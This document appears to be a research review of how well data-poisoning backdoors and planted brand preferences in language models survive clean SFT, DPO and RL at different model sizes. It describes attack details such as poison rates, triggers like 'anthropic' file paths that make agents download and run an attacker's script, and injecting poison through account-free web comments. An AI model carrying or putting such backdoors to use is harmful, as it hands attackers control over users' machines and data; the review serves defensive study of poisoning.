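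A backdoor's initial strength greatly affects how much of it survives clean SFT. Among versions of the 7B model that differed mainly in initial strength, the weakest had an ASR of 23% after clean SFT and the strongest up to 95%. The 7B model may therefore have kept more of its backdoor than the 30B model because it had learned it better. Size doesn't necessarily explain that difference in learning, since the larger model had learned the backdoor less well.

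The 30B model is also a doubtful comparison because planting the backdoor damaged its coding ability. It solved 101 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, before the planting and 20 afterwards, and training on clean data did not recover the loss. The two smaller models had solved none at first and improved with training. A developer who tested the 30B model would probably notice the damage and choose another model.

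The learning rate may be the cause. The researchers used 0.00005 for every model, both when planting the backdoor and in clean SFT. If that was too high for the 30B model, it could have damaged the model's abilities and then made clean SFT weaken the backdoor more than usual. At this rate, the link between size and persistence disappeared in the Qwen2.5 follow-up to the Llama repetition.

How much of the backdoor remains also depends on which clean data the developer has. The researchers trained the 7B model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and its ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. When they instead continued training on 4,871 records the model had not seen, it fell to 2%. The new records showed failed attempts at software tasks, while the originals showed successful ones, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. Still, further training could remove most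 of the 20% ASR that had set the 7B model apart. The researchers extended training only for this model, so it is unclear whether the others would have levelled off in the same way.

### Clean training after SFT

RL changed the ASR very little in the main test. It fell by one point in the 3B model, stayed the same in the 7B and rose by one point in the 30B. The largest change was in the early-trigger test, where the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 cases a difference of this size could easily be chance.

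The RL stage had little chance to erase the backdoors, so these results don't show that RL in general cannot remove them. The learning rate in this stage was a hundredth of the SFT rate, and there were 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for SFT. The product of learning rate and number of updates, a crude guide to how far the weights can move, was therefore 2,000 times smaller for RL. The amount of RL also differed across model sizes, because the 3B model practised on only a quarter as many tasks per update as the other two.

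In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents that browse the web or use a company's software tools, so that a trigger makes them leak confidential user information. Here too, RL with task scores left the backdoors in place, though it made the agents better at their ordinary tasks. This is unsurprising if the trigger never appears during training, because then the agent never leaks anything that could lower its score.

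The outcome was different when the later training addressed the planted behaviour itself. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* compares sizes, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 billion. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that were followed by a certain phrase. About 90 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 90%. The researchers then trained the models on clean human preferences for harmless answers, using either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Anthropic used on its sleeper agents. The ASR fell to nearly zero at every size.

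This kind of training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, the direct opposite of what the backdoor does. The software agents' RL included no such reward. All four models ended at the bottom of the scale, so the result does not help to rank the sizes. Shorter or milder training might have separated them.

Size made a difference only when the researchers poisoned the preference data for the PPO stage as well. The 1.7B model resisted even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, while the larger models complied with harmful requests with 5% poisoned. The researchers describe this as a capacity threshold. Because the later data contained the same backdoor, the result doesn't show how size affects retention under clean training. The small model might have forgotten more, or it might only have been harder to backdoor through poisoned rewards.

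The paper argues that clean preference training deactivates the earlier backdoor without eliminating it. Poisoned PPO succeeded straight after poisoned SFT, but this is weak support for the claim because no clean stage came between the two. When the researchers put clean DPO between them, it largely suppressed the SFT backdoor in both 8B models, and poisoned PPO could not bring it back. Clean DPO therefore seems to have removed more than the surface behaviour, at least at that size.

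Huang and colleagues used only one model, so they could not compare sizes, but their results show how much outcomes can vary at a single size. When they installed a second backdoor over the first, the first disappeared in about 56% of the experiments and stayed fully active in about 15%. It never stayed fully active when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. These percentages do not apply directly to clean training, which installs no second backdoor. But if outcomes vary anywhere near as much after clean training, testing one backdoor in each of three models is too little to reveal a trend with size.

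## Four pretraining attacks in five models up to 7 billion parameters

In the sleeper agents work and the Llama and Qwen experiments, the backdoors were all added to models that were already pretrained. An attacker who can only post text on the web has to insert a backdoor during pretraining, and it then has to survive the training that turns the model into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether it can, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes on slightly poisoned text, turned them into chatbots with clean SFT and DPO, and compared them with unpoisoned models. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, but only one, which made models leak their prompts, seemed to work better in larger models.

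### Pretraining on poisoned text

The five models used the design of OLMo, an open model family. The team used the standard 1 and 7 billion parameter versions and built others with 604 million, 2 billion and 4 billion parameters by changing the number and width of the layers. The team trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the text in a full OLMo run.

Poison made up 0.1% of this text, or 100 million tokens, scattered at random. Each attack had its own set of five models, so the attacks could not interfere with one another. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five well-known models. None of these formats matched the one the team used in post-training, since a real attacker would not know it. A backdoor therefore had to carry over to a new format to survive.

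The team post-trained the models with SFT on helpful conversations and on safe responses from a public dataset of human preferences, then with DPO on the same data, and used no RL. They called an attack persistent if poisoned models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones after both stages. This is a weak criterion, because a backdoor that had lost most of its strength would still meet it.

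### Gibberish and leaked prompts

In the simplest attack, the trigger makes the model reply with random characters. A publisher might plant such a backdoor to stop chatbots from using its web pages. The team added the trigger to ordinary instructions and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to measure the perplexity of each reply, which is how improbable the text is according to that model. They counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that Llama gave a typical token a probability below 1%.

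The gibberish backdoor persisted at all five sizes. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts and behaved like unpoisoned models when the trigger was absent. Rates this high can make differences between the sizes hard to detect.

Lower poison rates should reveal more, and the team also pretrained all five sizes at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. At 0.01%, results for every size were similar to those at 0.1%. Gibberish clearly persisted at 0.001% (1 million poisoned tokens) and above. The team saw no pattern in the gibberish results that model size clearly explained.

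All the models trained on the same amount of text, so a given poison rate meant the same amount of poison in each. These runs therefore could not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more. Souly and colleagues later found that the number matters far more.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. An earlier study estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a public snapshot. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so Wikipedia edits alone could poison up to 0.27% of the total. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of Olmo 3's corpus, so the same calculation gives roughly 0.004%, which is far below 0.1% but above the 0.001% at which gibberish persisted.

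The prompt-leaking backdoor makes the model repeat its input word for word when the trigger appears. An attacker could use it to steal a company's instructions for its chatbot, or private information in them. The team scored how much of the prompt each reply leaked by finding the longest series of tokens that appears in both the prompt and the reply in the same order, with gaps allowed. In one printed sample from the poisoned 7B model, taken before post-training, the reply repeats 24 of the prompt's 39 words in order but skips 15 in the middle. That is a leak of about 62% when counted in words, although the paper describes the copy as exact.

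For comparison, the team gave unpoisoned models a handcrafted request to reveal their prompts. In the 604M model, the backdoor leaked slightly less than the handcrafted request. In the larger models, it leaked more, and taking several replies to each prompt increased leakage more for the backdoor than for the handcrafted request.

This is the study's only sign of an effect of size, and it may not be related to persistence. In the first version of the paper, the team suggested that larger models may learn malicious patterns more readily during pretraining. In the conference version, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggested instead that the cause was larger models' better ability to follow instructions. Either could make the backdoor stronger in a large model without making it harder to remove. Larger models may also be better at copying long passages.

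The handcrafted request is also a shifting baseline, because its success depends on how well the unpoisoned model follows instructions. An attacker can use it to judge whether poisoning is worth the trouble, but a retention figure requires a different baseline.

### Jailbreaks and planted beliefs

The jailbreak backdoor was meant to make models comply with harmful requests that ended in the trigger. After post-training, however, tests with an automatic safety classifier gave no consistent evidence that poisoned models of any size were less safe than unpoisoned ones. The team first concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor, and contrasted this result with Anthropic's sleeper agents.

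Zhang and colleagues dropped that conclusion from the conference version, where they said that the models had never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model gives a coherent answer to a harmful question, and they suggested that teaching this may require poisoning more than 0.1% of the pretraining data.

If safety training had erased a working backdoor at five model sizes, that would be strong evidence that clean training removes backdoors. But if the models had no working backdoor to begin with, the result isn't evidence about persistence and doesn't conflict with the sleeper agents result.

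The printed samples fit the revised explanation better. Before post-training, the poisoned 7B model answered a triggered request with rambling text of no practical use. After post-training, the trigger often made poisoned models produce repetitive or incoherent text, while an unpoisoned model gave a safe answer to the same prompt. The trigger therefore still had an effect after SFT and DPO, though not the intended one. The classifier did not detect this effect because it checked only for unsafe content.

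The remaining attack planted beliefs and used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor in the strict sense. It was meant to make the model favour one product over a competitor, or state a falsehood, for every user. The team chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether California is larger than Texas. For each of these, they used 40 questions in the poisoned data and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one.

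After post-training, poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. There was no clear trend with size. This test is much easier to pass than the jailbreak test, because the model only has to prefer one ready-made sentence to another, not write anything coherent. The test also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, so it could miss a difference in how strongly small and large models favour the planted answers.

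### The problem with equal amounts of text

The advantage of giving every model the same text is that all five sizes received the same amounts of poison and clean data. But it also means that larger models get less training for their size. The table shows this, along with the average score of unpoisoned models on eight tests of general ability before any post-training. The last column gives the scores of the original OLMo models, which trained on the full dataset.

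| Model | Tokens per parameter | Average score in this study | Average score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604M | 166 | 47% | no such model |
| 1B | 100 | 49% | 56% |
| 2B | 50 | 50% | no such model |
| 4B | 25 | 50% | no such model |
| 7B | 14 | 51% | 63% |

The 7B model is the only one trained below the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. It has more than eleven times as many parameters as the smallest model but scored only four points higher. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 53% against the smallest model's 61%. The gap between the 1B and 7B models was two points in this study, compared with seven points for the fully trained versions.

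The formula behind the Chinchilla ratio explains why the scores are so close. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the formula's penalty for too little text is the same at every size, and only its penalty for too few parameters shrinks as models grow. The shortage of text therefore accounts for a larger share of the error that more text or parameters could remove in larger models.

Capability hardly varied among the models, so this experiment had little chance of showing whether large models keep backdoors better because they are more capable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of their attacks may have shown no pattern with size because the models were not fully trained. Souly and colleagues object to the design because developers normally give larger models more text. Prompt leaking still grew with size, so it might grow more steeply in models trained on text in proportion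 to their size.

Scaling the training text with model size would have created a different problem, because at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1% the 7B model would have received almost twelve times as much poison as the 604M model.

### No measurement before post-training

For most of the attacks, Zhang and colleagues report sample outputs but no success rates from before post-training, because the base models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. Without those rates, readers cannot calculate how much of each backdoor survived post-training. A large model that leaks more of its prompts than a small one after post-training may have kept its backdoor better or learned it better to begin with.

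The team could probably have scored every base model in the chat formats used in the poison, since the 7B model could already reproduce them before post-training. The scores before and after post-training would then have come from different formats, but the earlier ones would still have given a rough starting point. Gibberish is easier to measure before post-training. Souly and colleagues chose a similar gibberish backdoor because they could test it during pretraining, without fine-tuning.

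The team measured the attacks after SFT and again after DPO. Comparing these results can show what DPO did to a backdoor, but not the effect of SFT, which is the first clean training the model receives and teaches it the new chat format.

Each combination of attack, poison rate and size also seems to have been pretrained only once, presumably because pretraining is expensive. The team planned to release 105 models, one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Without repeated runs, small differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tries a cheaper approach, using Zhang and colleagues' code to plant both the gibberish and the prompt-leaking backdoor in a single training run, alongside several unrelated experiments. If backdoors planted together do not affect one another, this would make repeated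 runs at each size more affordable.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the effect of model size on vulnerability to poisoning "remains an open question". They noted that several earlier studies had found larger models more susceptible, while another had found no clear relationship. They also proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs and check how many remain after post-training. This would provide evidence from fully trained models far larger than academic researchers can afford to pretrain.

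Hu and colleagues later addressed some of these limits in smaller models by keeping every model above 20 tokens per parameter and measuring the attack after every stage of training.

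## Command-running agents pretrained at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters

The clearest recent case of a backdoor working better in larger models comes from Hu and colleagues, who pretrained models on poisoned text and turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. With one trigger, the finished agents' attack success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This is good evidence that the larger agents were more dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they lost the backdoor more slowly, because most of the gap was already there after SFT, the first stage of clean training, and the base models could not yet show the backdoor reliably.

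### From poisoned text to a working agent

The team trained three models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of that text, or about 500,000 short documents. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

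One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without any action by the attacker. The other was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. Each model's training data contained only one of these triggers.

The team also compared two kinds of poison document. Some stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system works, and others demonstrated it in a sample conversation. Stating the rule worked far better. Agents trained on demonstrations reached an ASR of only 3.2% at 4B with the path trigger, and 0.0% at every size with the rare string. Those rates are too low to compare sizes, so the figures below are for documents that state the rule.

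Clean post-training began with five passes of SFT over about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them terminal tasks and the rest general or safety data. It continued with DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, then RL on 200 terminal tasks. The team repeated the whole process, including pretraining, with three random seeds.

The team tested the agents on about 1,000 new requests per trigger, with 32 attempts at each request. The table shows Pass@32, the share of requests on which at least one attempt contained the command. Unpoisoned models never wrote the command, so the figures need no correction.

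| Trigger | Size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Lowest and highest seed after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5%, 30.6% |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4%, 83.5% |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9%, 96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0%, 3.6% |
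| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3%, 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8%, 20.0% |

The path trigger looks far stronger than the rare string, but the two tests used different kinds of request. The path appeared in requests to set up a machine or service, where downloading and running a script is natural. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on tasks such as finding files, and excluded any that involved downloading or installing. The poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts at these tasks when the string was absent. The team reports no matching test of the setup requests without the path, so some of the 92.7% could be a response to the kind of request and not to the path.

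### What 32 attempts do to the comparison

If an agent writes the command with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all 32 attempts fail is (1−p)^32, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^32. Even when p is small, the chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. The paper adds that the calculation may not hold when some requests are harder than others.

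The third column below is back-calculated from the path results, assuming that all requests are alike. Hu and colleagues also report the success rate per attempt (Pass@1) in an appendix.

| Size | Pass@32 after RL | Rate per attempt if all requests were alike | Measured rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |

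The measured rate for the 4B agents is more than six times the calculated one, so their chance of writing the command must have varied between requests. If an agent always wrote the command on half of the requests and never on the others, its Pass@1 and Pass@32 would both be 50%. If it had a 50% chance on every request, Pass@1 would still be 50% but Pass@32 would be almost 100%. The 4B agents must have been between these two cases, with a high chance on many requests and a very low chance on a few.

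Averaging over seeds also distorts the calculation, but not enough to explain the gap. Every 4B run had a per-attempt rate of at least 37.2%, while the highest Pass@32 of the three, 96.7%, would imply a rate of only about 10%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found similar unevenness in mathematics problems and in attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. On any single problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems improves much more slowly if a few of them have extremely low success rates. With 32 attempts, a request that sets off the backdoor 10% of the time counts almost as much as one that sets it off every time (97% against 100%). Pass@32 is therefore closer to a count of the requests that can set off the backdoor at all than to a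 measure of how often each one does.

ASR rises with model size under both measures, but more evenly under Pass@32. By that measure, it rises by 39 percentage points from the 0.6B to the 1.7B agents and by 41 from the 1.7B to the 4B agents. Under Pass@1, it rises by 10 points and then by 40. The 4B agents' ASR is about 7 times the 0.6B agents' under Pass@32 and about 70 times under Pass@1.

The number of attempts also matters when comparing studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing a success rate over many attempts with one for a single attempt is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In their tests of Llama 2 chat models, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as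 the settings made the outputs more random. For a study that gives its model one attempt per prompt, the comparable figure is 50.9%, not 92.7%.

### Retention after SFT

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the rare link between trigger and command through post-training. If this advantage arose during DPO and RL, the gap between model sizes should have widened in those stages, but it hardly did. With the path trigger, the 4B agents' Pass@32 was 6.5 times that of the 0.6B agents after SFT and 7.1 times after RL.

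Retention from the end of SFT to the end of RL was 92% at 0.6B, 93% at 1.7B and 101% at 4B for the path trigger, and 68%, 59% and 80% for the rare string. The 4B agents had the highest retention with both triggers, but the rare-string figures do not rise steadily with size, and the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. For the path trigger, the two larger sizes differ more clearly in pass@1, the rate per attempt, which fell from 14.1% to 10.9% at 1.7B (77% retention) and rose slightly at 4B, from 48.7% to 50.9%.

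DPO and RL were also a mild test of the backdoor's persistence. SFT took roughly 11,000 updates at a learning rate of up to 0.00004, whereas DPO took about 220 at no more than 0.000001. RL used a higher rate than DPO, 0.00002, but trained on only 200 tasks. A backdoor that survives these stages intact might still fade under heavier clean training, and differences between the model sizes might then appear.

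### What happened during SFT

Any large difference in retention must therefore have arisen during SFT. Retention is hardest to measure at this stage because the base models did not yet know the test format, so their ASR can be misleading. Before SFT, one of the three 4B runs with the path trigger had a Pass@32 of 85.0%, and the other two had 1.3% and about 4%. After SFT, all three were between 83.8% and 97.7%. The SFT data contained no poison, so the two low-scoring models must also have learned the backdoor during pretraining.

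The seed ranges contain one hint in favour of the team's hypothesis. Before SFT, every 0.6B model with the path trigger had a Pass@32 of at least 3.0%, but afterwards one was at 0.2%. That model lost at least 93% of its measured ASR during the stage that brought the backdoor out in the larger models. The 4B model that started at 85.0% still had at least 83.8% after SFT. This is consistent with faster forgetting in small models, but it is only one run at each size, and the small model's backdoor was weak to begin with.

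Pretraining and SFT used the same learning rates at every model size, so a lower rate cannot explain the 4B models' high ASR. If larger models need smaller steps, SFT was harsher on the 4B models than on the others.

### Other ways to get the same trend

Larger models may simply have learned the backdoor better. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and pretrained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on the mixture. Models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies, while slightly larger ones answered more than 60% of the questions about them correctly. When biographies made up a smaller share of the mixture, a model had to be larger to memorise them. The researchers argue that a model uses its limited capacity where it reduces prediction error most,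 which for a small model is on ordinary web text.

A threshold like this could produce a steep rise in ASR with size and no difference in forgetting. But the comparison is loose, because the biographies in that experiment contained over a million separate facts and made up at least 10% of the text, against 0.1% for the poison. The backdoor is a single rule that the poisoned documents repeat about once every 200,000 tokens, while each biography appeared only about once every 320 million tokens at the 10% share. A much smaller model should be able to learn a rule that appears so often and takes so little capacity to store.

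Larger models may also be better at acting on a rule they have read. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then tested whether they would behave as described without the description in the prompt. Success rose with size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also stated a rule that the model had to apply. A 0.6B agent might keep the rule through post-training but fail to use it when choosing a command, which would look the same as forgetting in the final ASR.

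This ambiguity affects any pretraining study that measures only the finished model's ASR. That figure combines how well the model learned the backdoor, how much of the backdoor survived, and how well the model can express it in the final format. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues also measure after every stage, which is enough to show that DPO and RL contributed little, but they lack a reliable baseline for SFT.

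A better starting point would be the probability the base model assigns to the planted command when the trigger appears in ordinary text like the poisoned documents. Measuring that probability again after SFT would show whether the association had weakened, even in a model that never writes the command as an agent. Graf and colleagues used likelihoods this way for planted brand preferences.

### Seeds and smaller amounts of poison

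The path result is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. All three 4B runs finished above all six runs at the smaller sizes, which would happen only once in 84 times if size made no difference. The results for the two smaller sizes overlap, however, since the highest 0.6B run ended at 30.6% and the lowest 1.7B run at 24.4%.

The rare-string result is much less certain. One 4B run ended at 20.0%, nearly twice the average of 10.5% for its size. Another ended at 3.8%, barely above the best 0.6B run. A study with one seed per size could easily have found the 1.7B model more vulnerable than the 4B one.

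This seems to have happened in the team's additional runs, which used fewer poisoned documents and a single seed. The amount of training text grew with model size, at about 25 tokens per parameter, from 15 billion tokens at 0.6B to 40 billion at 1.7B and 100 billion at 4B. With 50,000 rare-string documents at every size, the final Pass@32 was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The 1.7B model scored higher than any of the three models in the main experiment, which had seen about ten times as many poisoned documents. The most likely reason is chance variation between runs, though the smaller amount of clean text may also have contributed.

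Hu and colleagues write that ASR rose with size in every configuration, and they expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. The 50,000-document runs did not follow this pattern. Of the team's runs, these most closely match normal practice, in which larger models get more text, but one run per size is too few to establish the opposite trend. With only 250 documents, which was enough for a gibberish backdoor in the models of Souly and colleagues, ASR after post-training was 0.0% in all five runs, including one at 4B with the path trigger.

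## Planted preferences that larger models lose more of in instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues could not measure how much of their backdoor survived SFT, because their base models could barely show it. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by planting brand preferences, which a base model can show. They gave models of five sizes the same SFT and measured the preference before and after. The larger models generally kept a smaller share of it. This is the most direct evidence that larger models lose more of what an attacker plants in pretraining, but the preference has no trigger, so a backdoor might behave differently.

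### Planting a preference through public comments

Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment sections in their sample of Common Crawl, most of them on WordPress, and about 23% of these pages let people post without an account. A comment is ordinary text within the page, so a crawler collects it along with the article. The team confirmed this on their own copies of a WordPress site to avoid affecting real ones. Advertisements were a poor way to get text into the crawl because they load only when a browser runs the page's code, so none of the million or so advertising slots in the sample contained a text advertisement.

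An audit of Common Crawl has already found state-adjacent propaganda in the archive, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council.

A preference was chosen over a triggered behaviour because some developers use a language model to rephrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it, and preferences are more likely to survive this. Graf and colleagues rephrased the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues in this way. Claims that one thing is better than another survived in 65% of documents. The trigger string of the jailbreak attack survived in under 7%, and the random characters of the gibberish attack in about 1%.

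The planted preferences were for Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. Each poisoned example was a short question with an answer praising the favoured brand. The five models had 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The amounts of text and poison both grew in step with model size. For SFT, the team used the chat and safety parts of the data that Ettinger and colleagues assembled for Olmo 3.

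### Retention at five sizes

The score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand than to the opposite answer. The effect of the poison is this score minus that of a clean model of the same size. At a poison rate of 0.01%, for example, the 65M model scored 64.8% before SFT and its clean counterpart scored 55.3%, an effect of 9.5 points. After SFT the scores were 62.0% and 56.5%, an effect of 5.5 points, so the model retained 58% of the effect.

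The table gives the effect in points before and after SFT at each poison rate, averaged over the three pairs of brands, with retention in brackets.

| Model | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) |
| 150M | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) |
| 260M | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) |
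| 709M | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3B | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) |

Graf and colleagues' figure of under 15% retention for the two largest models holds only at the highest poison rate. At the lower rates, these models retained between 14% and 21%. The 1.3B model also retained slightly more than the 709M model at every rate, so retention stops falling with size at 709M.

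Some of these differences are too small to trust. In the 709M model, the effect after SFT was 1.5, 2.7 and 0.9 points as the amount of poison rose a hundredfold. More poison should not leave a weaker preference, so these figures probably vary by a point or two by chance. If the 65M model's effect after SFT were off by one point in either direction, its retention could be anywhere from 27% to 93% at the lowest poison rate, but only from 34% to 45% at the highest. The gap between the smallest and largest models at the two higher rates is therefore fairly reliable, but the order of the 709M and 1.3B models is not.

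The decline also appeared when the team changed the speaker labels in the poison, which were "user" and "assistant" in the main experiment. With the labels "Q" and "A", retention at the 0.1% rate fell from 45% in the smallest model to 11% in the largest. With no labels, it fell from 51% to nothing measurable.

The larger models' greater exposure to poison does not explain why they kept less of its effect. The 709M model at a poison rate of 0.001% saw about 280,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 260,000 that the 65M model saw at 0.01%. The effects before SFT were also similar, at 11.1 and 9.5 points, but the larger model kept 14% of its effect and the smaller one kept 58%. When both models are compared at their next higher poison rate, the larger kept 15% and the smaller 40%. Neither comparison controls for the amount of clean text, of which the larger model saw about 11 times as much.

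Retention can fall with size even when the finished models are about equally affected. At the 0.1% rate, the effect before SFT was about the same at every size, so the differences afterwards arose during SFT. At 0.001%, the effect before SFT was almost four times as large in the 1.3B model as in the 65M model, but the larger model lost more of it during SFT. The two ended at 2.3 and 1.8 points. Testing only the finished models would have shown almost no difference by size. For the same reason, the lack of a clear size trend in Zhang and colleagues' planted beliefs is not evidence for or against a fall in retention.

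DFRLab argues that once harmful content is in a model's weights, the only fix is a full retrain. That claim looks too strong for mild preferences like these, since ordinary SFT removed at least 79% of the measured effect in the two largest models, though the preference may still be in the weights.

### One recipe and a change of format

According to Graf and colleagues, the same SFT recipe preserves a smaller proportion of the poison's effect as models grow. This means the loss occurs during SFT, but it doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that the recipe was harsher on the larger models.

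The team used a learning rate of 0.00008 and two passes through the data at every size, the same settings that Ettinger and colleagues used for their 7B instruction model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in pretraining, under one common way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls roughly in proportion to the network's width. It adds that almost all the literature on learning rates is about pretraining. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) provides some direct evidence from fine-tuning. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with LoRA and found that the larger ones did best at lower rates.

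*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compared models that had reached the same training error in SFT and found that those trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. A learning rate that is relatively high for the 1.3B model could therefore also make it lose more of the planted preference.

The learning rate was probably not too high for the 1.3B model, since it suited a model five times as large. It may instead have been too low for the 65M model, which would then have kept its preference because SFT changed it less. Repeating SFT at several learning rates for each size would separate this effect from that of size itself.

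Graf and colleagues also changed the test format after SFT. They tested each base model in the format of its own poison, but they tested the finished models in the chat format used in SFT. A preference tied to the original format could remain in the weights without appearing in the second test. If larger models tie what they learn more closely to its format, they would seem to forget more.

The unlabelled poison gives a slight hint of this. It looked least like a chat, and its effect after SFT was the weakest in the three largest models, though the strongest in the two smallest. Testing the finished models in the poison's own format would show how much of the preference remained.

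### Preferences that survive instruction tuning

Larger models do not lose every preference in SFT. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that nobody had planted. They asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. They then asked for each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if the model's favourite answer dominated in both tests, and shallow if it dominated only in the first.

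The base model had deep preferences on 9.8% of the prompts, and the model after SFT had them on 10.8%. The preferences themselves could still have changed a good deal, because SFT may have removed some and added others. Among the model's deepest preferences after SFT, 62% matched the base model's favourite answer, compared with 21% among the shallowest. These percentages are shares of the preferences present after SFT, so they don't measure how many of the base model's preferences survived.

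Further fine-tuning to make the answers more varied cut deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove. But after SFT, shallow preferences were more than twice as common as deep ones, at 25.0% of prompts. If the further fine-tuning started from those levels, it cut both kinds by about two-fifths.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. Models kept most of the biases they acquired in pretraining, whichever instruction dataset the researchers used afterwards. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that larger models forget less general knowledge in instruction tuning, the opposite of the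 trend for planted preferences.

The difference may arise because natural preferences draw on many kinds of text. Monarch butterflies, for example, may appear in schoolbooks, news stories and gardening advice. The planted preferences came from short, similarly built exchanges that made up at most 0.1% of the training data. They may have been closer to the shallow kind, which depend on how someone asks the question. None of the three studies planted any preferences, so they do not test this explanation.

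### Behaviour that appears only with a trigger

Clean SFT corrects a model mainly on inputs like those in its data. A brand preference can affect the answer whenever a user asks which of two products is better, and ordinary chat data is likely to contain similar questions with balanced answers. A backdoor with a rare trigger affects only inputs that clean data never contains, so the training doesn't directly correct it. On this reasoning, an untriggered preference should fade faster than such a backdoor.

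Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, observed such a difference in GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned it on insecure code, which also makes a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Harmful answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but they were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for the answer in Python code, as in the original training data.

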